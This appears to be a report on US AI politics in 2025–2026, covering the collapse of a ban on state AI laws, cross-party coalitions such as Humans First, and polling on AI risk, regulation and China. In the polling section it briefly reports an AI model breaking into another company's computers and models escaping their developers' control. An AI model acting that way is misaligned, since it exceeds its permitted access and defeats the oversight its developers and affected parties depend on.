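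Senate rules generally keep matters unrelated to the budget out of a reconciliation bill, and on 5 June Cruz released a version that tied the ban to federal funding. Roll Call (2025) reported that states would have to pause their AI laws to get a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, paid through a federal broadband programme. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, reports Cantwell's argument that the wording put the programme's entire $42 billion at stake.

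Axios (2025) found in June that opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws had very different reasons. Some were defending states' rights, and others wanted to protect consumers while Congress did nothing. Mike Davis, founder of the Article III Project, a conservative advocacy group, told Bannon's audience that the ban would give large technology companies "the green light to censor conservatives". He had in mind bills in Florida, Texas and other states that conservatives had supported because they felt silenced online. Vance said he could "go both ways" because he did not want California's rules to control AI but did want to protect country musicians in Nashville from having their work stolen.

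Davis also texted Trump directly, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked the leaders of Congress to remove the ban. They praised the rest of the bill and accepted that AI was "the next front in industrial competition" with China. But they wrote that this contest did not justify sacrificing Americans' "health, safety, and prosperity". They cited state laws the ban would suspend, such as an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI.

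Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, Inside Privacy reported. Cantwell called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies" in a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it could let the companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

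Blackburn and Cantwell together proposed removing the ban. Early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting against.

The margin makes the opposition look much larger than it was. Cruz urged senators to remove the ban after his deal collapsed, and many of the Republicans who voted with him had liked the idea in May. Opponents needed far fewer than the 99 votes they got. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republicans would be enough. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* had already counted five who opposed the ban or had concerns about it.

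Almost everyone on the right still framed AI as a race with China. After losing, Cruz said China would be pleased. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had opposed the ban, told the Associated Press that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

### Four joint statements

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Besides Bannon, Beck and the AI scientists, the signers included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Prince Harry, and two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October.

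In January 2026 the institute invited several of these camps to a meeting in New Orleans. The Verge described church leaders sitting beside union representatives, and organisers hoping "that none of them would kill each other". The participants produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published that March. Its main demand is that humans stay in charge of AI, and it repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. It also opposes AI monopolies and calls for chatbots to be tested before release, as drugs must be, and for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

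Bannon, Rice and Beck signed again, joined by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The list of organisations is less impressive than its length suggests, because it includes a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence and names a company called Acid Ranger LLC more than once.

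The Humans First letter of 18 May 2026, from Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies, had a narrower group of signers and a more precise demand. They asked Trump to issue an executive order requiring frontier models to be tested and approved. Google, Microsoft and other companies had already agreed to let the government examine their most advanced models early, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). The signers wanted to make such reviews compulsory and let the government refuse approval.

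The two camps were Trump's movement and the AI safety community. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon and the right-wing 1776 Project PAC's Ryan Girdusky alongside Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

An unusual coalition formed around *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and lobbying, organised the statement. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of weakening its safety pledges. They say the public must reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

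The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, Bannon's former colleague Joe Allen, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told Constantin (2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*) that the signers "disagree on almost everything". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

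### How the warning crosses party lines

Vague wording lets people sign the same statement for different reasons. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the October statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026) quotes both in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Proof that superintelligence was safe would satisfy Russell's demand, but it would not necessarily answer Moore's moral objection. No such proof exists, so both could sign the same sentence.

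The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is looser still, because its signers agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. One principle is that people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates. Sanders could read that as support for his public fund, and Hawley as support for protecting jobs. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on legal liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

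The statement against Anthropic shows how one complaint can appeal to people who want opposite things. Its signers accuse the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge that appeals to accelerationists, who dislike regulation. Constantin reported that the Center for AI Safety, in its own announcement, accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. That accusation is more likely to anger people who want stricter rules. A company could do both, but the two groups of critics would disagree about what it should have done instead.

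Voters also pay attention to who is speaking. Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians "for social proof, for signaling". He thought Trump was signalling that technology executives were the good guys, while Blackburn, Greene and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were signalling the opposite. Such elite cues work better when the listener already trusts the speaker. A *War Room* listener might dismiss a warning from Sanders but take the same warning seriously from Bannon, who would seem to have no reason to embarrass Trump.

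AI safety groups have sought out such messengers. Members of the Center for AI Safety asked Brendan Steinhauser, the former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, to suggest someone to lead the conservative half of Humans First. He recommended Amy Kremer, another veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, she helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. That history would repel most progressives, but it makes her loyalty to Trump hard to question.

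A shared dislike of large technology companies also helps unite political opponents, and AI gave them another reason to distrust those companies. Thierer told the Associated Press that hostility to the companies was "the differentiating factor" in the defeat of his idea. Many conservatives resented them for removing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Many Democrats wanted to break up their monopolies, and some populist Republicans had already joined Democrats in supporting antitrust cases.

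### The organisations in between

Several groups carry arguments from one camp to another. One is the Future of Life Institute, which organised the first two statements and whose early supporters included Elon Musk and the software investor Jaan Tallinn, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. It also works with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who in March 2026 told state agencies to develop training for crisis counsellors with the institute, along with a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

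Peyton Hornberger, head of communications at the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the movement has "two big buckets" of concerns: immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and existential threats. Someone drawn to the group by the first will also hear about the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which describes itself as bipartisan, focuses on Congress. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, said the movement should build on the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against fake sexual images that passed with support from both parties and from Melania Trump.

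These groups have a practical reason to emphasise everyday harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group run by former marketers, found the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

Sacks blames the public's fear on the money behind such groups. He accused Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, according to Fortune (2025). But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Seismic's finding also counts against him, because if the money had worked as he says, one would expect Americans to worry most about the danger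 that most concerns the donors.

### Is Humans First a front?

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer who also advises the political group Innovation Council Action, called Humans First "a censorship vehicle" built by the effective altruist left. Sacks shared the article in March 2026 in a post viewed more than 21 million times, and Musk called it "troubling". The accusation later spread to other conservative outlets. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, said the group was using a leftist network to organise protests. Curtis (2026) made a similar charge for the conservative site Townhall in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

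The records support part of it. Oliver Zhang, the Center for AI Safety's managing director, and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated the organisation in California in January 2026. The center also lent it money. By August Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. The center itself had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. (Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

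Kremer denied taking money from Moskovitz. "I don't know who he is," she told the Washington Examiner for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), adding that he had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had become independent before she joined. Her denial may be literally true, since the loan came from the center, but a group that still owes money to the organization that founded it is not fully independent. She could answer much of the suspicion by publishing the loan's amount and terms.

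The claim that the conservatives are fake is much weaker. Allen was using the phrase "Humans First" by May 2025, before he began talking to the center about an organisation. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he said in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Kremer's hires include a surrogate from Trump's 2016 campaign and a former senior adviser in his first administration. A left-wing front would also be unlikely to hire Cathy Latham, a new director who signed a false certificate stating that Trump had won Georgia in 2020.

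Local opposition to data centres also arose independently of Humans First. At a demonstration in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in July 2026, Transformer found more than 30 people, including Republicans, Democrats and critics of both parties, who wanted to stop a local data centre. Few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned that day who Kremer was.

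Humans First began as a project of an AI safety nonprofit that had received effective altruist money and recruited conservatives to reach other conservatives. That is a fair reason to ask who funds the group, but it does not show that the left runs it or that its members don't believe what they say. Some of its accusers also have a stake in the dispute. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC.

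Some investors have blamed China, rather than the left, for opposition to data centres. After hundreds of people in Utah protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre, its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, called the organisers "proxies for the Chinese government". He later admitted that he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, sees this as a way to dismiss local opposition without answering it. The accusation also turns the race framing against people whose complaint may have nothing to do with China. Opponents in Utah said the developers had pushed the project through without properly consulting the public.

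### Where the alliance breaks

The coalition of 2025 only had to stop a ban on state AI laws, so its members could work together despite disagreeing about what those laws should contain and how long the states should keep control. Blackburn wanted Congress eventually to override state laws with federal rules on children's safety and privacy. Paxton wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with the states free to handle the rest. Greene objected to the ban as a violation of states' rights. When Trump turned to an executive order against state laws that December, several of them could object again without having settled these disagreements.

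The people who signed the statement against Anthropic disagree even more about remedies. The founder of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, signed alongside Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, PauseAI would still want to stop its competitors, while Verdon would presumably support them. The signers avoided this disagreement by not asking for any law.

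Smaller alliances may last longer because their members need to agree on less. Lawmakers can write a data privacy bill together without agreeing about superintelligence, and Axios reported that Casar has begun looking for libertarian Republicans who will help close the loopholes that let data brokers collect Americans' personal information from companies.

Disagreement over Trump is harder for the two sides to set aside. Humans First began with a conservative wing led by Kremer and a progressive wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. At a church in Manhattan in March 2026, McCoy told about 75 people that they should fight out their other disagreements, but "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. A month later the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", and the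 progressives began forming their own.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right work in completely different ways. She told Transformer, "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris." Accusations that the group was secretly left-wing also seem to have contributed to the split, since Trump tends to distrust groups friendly with Democrats. Allen, who wanted a movement outside both parties, quit over the decision.

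The split let the signers of the May letter address Trump as a friend. They praised his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership", a phrase few progressives would have endorsed. But the split did not end suspicion on the right. Liberals still came to the group's data centre protests that summer with anti-Trump signs, and conservative outlets disavowed the group. Chris Barron, its spokesman, answered that MAGA had grown by converting people into Republican voters. He told Axios he was confident that Trump would eventually "understand what the base of his party wants".

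## What does the American public think of AI, and how far do the parties differ?

Polls support Barron's position. In 2026, most Republicans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and that the government had done too little to regulate it. An even larger share of Democrats agreed. The parties differed most on Trump's handling of AI. But few voters ranked AI among their most important issues.

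### What people fear

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned).

Quinnipiac asked what AI could "potentially" do, and someone who puts the chance at one in fifty may well be concerned, so its result doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The online magazine The Argument ran that poll of 3,008 people from 29 May to 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's computers, so events since then may explain part of the difference between the two polls.

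When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed answers. The University of Pennsylvania center surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July. Looking ahead ten years, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. In an earlier round in February and March, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research.

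Yet only 39% in the summer round expected AI's effect on the country as a whole to be negative. Another 35% expected it to be equally good and bad, and 18% expected it to be positive. Many people apparently think that new medicines will make up for some of the losses. Young adults were more pessimistic than older ones, with 47% of those under 30 expecting a negative effect, compared with 30% of those 65 or over.

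### When opinion turned

Public opinion of AI worsened mainly between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In March 2026, 55% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share was 53% in September, so it had not risen even though several companies found over the summer that their models had escaped their control.

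Public opinion was more mixed in the earlier poll. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 53% supported using AI to help the police identify suspects, and that people with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat while those with higher incomes tended to see a benefit. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 March, found that seven in ten thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. That same month, The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse.

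Americans have become more pessimistic about AI as they have used it more, according to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026). In the Annenberg figures, however, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. This suggests that the growing pessimism has some cause other than use. It doesn't show that using AI makes people like it more, because people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

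### Support for rules

About two-thirds to nine-tenths of Americans support regulating AI, depending largely on the question. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. The second question is a better test of support because it mentions a possible downside.

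Rasmussen Reports presented both sides when it asked 1,074 likely voters whether the government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. In the results, published on 22 September as *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% chose regulation and 26% chose the market. Support for regulation had been 61% in March, so the increase was within the poll's margin of error.

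In the summer round of Annenberg's survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Someone who wants rules but thinks the existing ones are enough would support regulation in Rasmussen's poll and answer "about the right amount" in Annenberg's. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that in the winter round, even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the government had done too little.

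Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was moving too quickly, 8% thought it was moving too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

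More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% said companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

A Future of Life Institute survey of adults, published in October 2025, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until its makers prove it safe. That is about twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, but people can support a pause when asked only about that and still prefer a slowdown when offered both. The institute also found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, close to the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who chose either to slow down or to stop.

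*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, though few people seem likely to oppose one. The group also reported that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and independent pollsters have found the same.

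Advocacy groups therefore do not seem to have invented the public's support for rules, but they choose their polls' questions and tend to ask ones that favor their cause. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's separate survey of Republicans. It also applies to polls without a named sponsor, because readers cannot tell who chose the questions.

### Three party gaps

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In an Economist/YouGov poll conducted between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

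Annenberg's summer survey found a much smaller gap between the parties, five points, on whether AI would be bad for the country. The gap may be smaller because Annenberg let people answer that the good and the harm would be equal, and about a third of each party did. Timing may also have mattered, since YouGov polled in the month when Trump called fears for human survival a hoax. No pollster asked the same question before and after he said it, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

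The parties also differ over regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. Another 31% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, and only 9% thought it had done too much. Most people in both parties want more regulation, and politicians and campaigners often describe support for it as bipartisan, but the parties are about as far apart on it as they are on the pace of development.

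The third gap is over Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll with no named sponsor, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. It found that 86% of Democrats disapproved of the policy, compared with 18% of Republicans.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
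| AI will be bad for the country (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Disapprove of Trump's AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

The last gap reflects views of Trump more than views of AI, since 95% of the Democrats in that poll disapproved of his performance as president. The Republican answers are more informative, because 77% of Republicans approved of the job he was doing but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the others were unsure (42% of all Republicans) rather than opposed. Many of them would therefore have no firm opinion to give up if Trump changed course, as Barron hopes he will.

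Labow found that 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Approval was only 19% in the online poll, mainly because 29% of its respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a side. Among people who gave an opinion, approval was 32% in the AP-NORC poll and 27% in the online poll.

The gap in worry between liberals and conservatives is fairly new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

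Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations. It wrote that the two parties had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while Republicans had grown more positive. Democrats may have been reacting to the companies' closeness to Trump or to their products, and a reputation ranking cannot show which.

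### What each party wants from the government

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal of government AI policy, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half considered promoting innovation highly important. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three goals.

Republicans were more likely to give high importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Slightly fewer than half of all adults rated competition with China as highly important, according to the Associated Press report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). People rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between beating China and staying safe.

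Hardly anyone in either party expects AI to help the US compete with China. In the winter round of Annenberg's survey, 5% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China". Among all adults, 43% expected a negative impact and 30% were not sure. The wording is ambiguous, since a negative impact could mean that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous. The result is still awkward for politicians who present AI as a race with China, because they promise that it will strengthen the country.

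Annenberg also asked who should take the lead in regulating AI. Only 15% of Republicans chose the states, the same share as among Democrats, even though Republican governors and senators had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws eight months earlier. More chose the federal government (47% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats), and the rest were unsure. Most people who oppose a ban on state laws may therefore oppose it because Congress has passed little to replace those laws, rather than because they want fifty sets of rules.

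### Why polls disagree about which party voters trust

On 15 September *The New York Times* and Siena released a poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. Rothschild (2026) pointed out in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that the difference was within the margin of error, but that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later Rasmussen reported that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI. Two other pollsters found that many people trusted or agreed with neither party.

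| Poll | Who answered | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 6–12 July | Adults | 21% | 24% | 51% |
| Times/Siena, released 15 September | Voters | 40% | 42% | Not reported by Axios |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, released 29 September | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% |

The answers that pollsters offered explain much of this. The Pew Research Center asked which party people agreed with on AI policy and included "Don't agree with either party" as an answer. Of the 1,793 people asked, 51% chose it (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). The next highest share for any issue was 33%, on the budget deficit. AP-NORC also let people say that they trusted neither party, or both equally. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control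 Of U.S. House* (2026), by contrast, the 13% who saw no difference between the parties had to volunteer that answer.

People who have to choose between the parties in a poll often choose their own, whatever they think of its AI policy. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. These gaps look much like those in an ordinary election. When AP-NORC did not make people choose a party, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said their own would do the better job.

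This does not explain the disagreement between the Times and Quinnipiac polls. Both found that about four in ten voters sided with the Democrats, but the shares siding with the Republicans differed by 13 points. A more Democratic sample in one poll is unlikely to be the reason, because the Democrats' average lead on the economy, immigration and the cost of living was about seven points in both.

A better explanation is that many Republicans have no settled view of their party's AI policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% of voters gave no opinion on AI, far more than on any of the other six issues. If the Times pollsters pressed undecided people harder, some undecided Republicans would have named their own party. The wording also differed. The Times asked which party voters trusted more to handle AI, while Quinnipiac asked which could do a better job.

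Opinion could also have changed between the two polls. Trump spent those weeks attacking critics of AI, and Rasmussen conducted the interviews that showed a Democratic advantage on 16, 17 and 20 September. But Rasmussen and Quinnipiac asked different questions of different samples, so the results don't establish that Trump's attacks reduced support for his party.

Support for either party on AI is weak enough that any of these things could matter. Daniller and colleagues found that only 17% of adults agreed strongly with either party on AI, compared with 43% on immigration. In the winter, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. The gap between the parties was also smallest on that issue, though 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans said Harris would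 have done better.

### How much AI matters to voters

In July Pew also asked half of its sample to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Only 2% mentioned technology or AI, compared with 27% for the economy. Yet in the other half of the sample, 49% were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, and another 31% were somewhat concerned.

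The first question measures salience and the second measures worry. People can be very concerned about many issues at once, but if they may name only one, they have to choose between AI and problems such as the cost of rent. In the same survey, 69% were very concerned about the cost of health care and 66% about the price of food and other goods.

The contrast is starker in Jain's figures on extinction. While 27% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, only 6% of voters put it among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the share among voters in general.

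Some of the voters who "don't care", according to the headline on Jain's poll, may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the highway all day and night. He also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Other voters may think both candidates are equally bad on AI, in which case the issue can hardly decide their vote. Half the public agreed with neither party.

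The low figures may also leave out people who care about AI's effects but don't name AI. Someone who blames a new data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably have told Pew they were worried about the cost of living. Both polls also came before September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the argument over human survival became front-page news.

In a Quinnipiac poll later that month, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. The question was only about AI, so the result does not show how many of them would vote for such a candidate despite disagreeing on taxes or abortion.

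## Does the China argument change what voters want?

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safer AI and a lead over China, more of them usually choose safety. Trump's voters are more divided, and results are closer when the question is about slowing down than when it is about stricter rules. These polls cannot show whether mentioning China changed anyone's mind, because they only record what people choose after China is mentioned. The most careful experiment on whether it does, from 2018, found that a warning about China's progress had no clear effect.

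### Safety or the lead

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a forced-choice question, which makes people pick between two things they may both want, such as safety and a lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if those rules might give China the lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored it than opposed it, even when told it might give China the lead.

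Swartz reported that in a March 2025 survey, majorities wanted to keep America ahead in AI and to slow China's development of it. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Many voters evidently want both the lead and stricter rules, and put safety first when they have to choose.

The Politico Poll had a closer result in September 2026, when 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, noted that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. These voters can believe AI is dangerous and still want to stay ahead without contradiction, like the politicians who cite its danger as a reason to race.

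Trump's voters also disagree among themselves. In Politico's May 2026 *Poll*, 54% of Trump voters who do not identify with MAGA put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China developed the technology faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China with fewer safeguards, so no majority favored racing China even among the voters closest to Trump. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market.

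In March 2026, the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Napolitan News Service (2026), which paid for the survey, reported that 43% said limited regulation was riskier, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure.

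The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI, commissioned another poll that month. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. As with the AP-NORC ratings of government goals, many people may want both, so this is weaker evidence than a forced choice would be.

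### Why the results differ

Pollsters present each option with different drawbacks. TIME reported that in a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could choose it for that reason.

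In a second survey question, which named China, 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China. The first option was also premised on America being ahead and able to impose limits on everyone else, so people who chose it were not agreeing to fall behind.

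Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) described the race less favorably. The firm asked 6,594 people whether the government should give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI or to helping American companies outcompete the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Helping workers won by 58% to 20%, and by 50% to 24% among Trump voters. Because of the wording, the result reflects views on layoffs and company profits as much as views on foreign competition.

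| Poll | Choice | Safety or workers | The race |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | Impose safety limits on every country, or outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Bigger risk: lightly regulated companies, or strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 33% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Help displaced workers, or outcompete the world | 58% | 20% |
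| Politico, May 2026 (MAGA Trump voters only) | Safe AI even if China moves faster, or beat China with fewer safeguards | 42% | 42% |

The difference between Change Research's majority and Politico's split in September probably has a similar cause. Someone who supports "stricter rules" may imagine sensible ones with few drawbacks, such as tests before release, but accepting a slowdown means accepting delay. Events could also have mattered, since Change Research polled five months before Trump began attacking people who warned of human extinction.

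The margin in favor of safeguards can be very large when a question doesn't mention China. In May 2026, 80% of registered voters told Fox News that AI regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Comparing this result with Rasmussen's 43% to 33% doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the two questions differ in nearly every other way. "The public interest" is hard to oppose, and almost everyone in the Fox poll chose one of the two options, while almost a quarter of Rasmussen's respondents were unsure.

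### How to test a message

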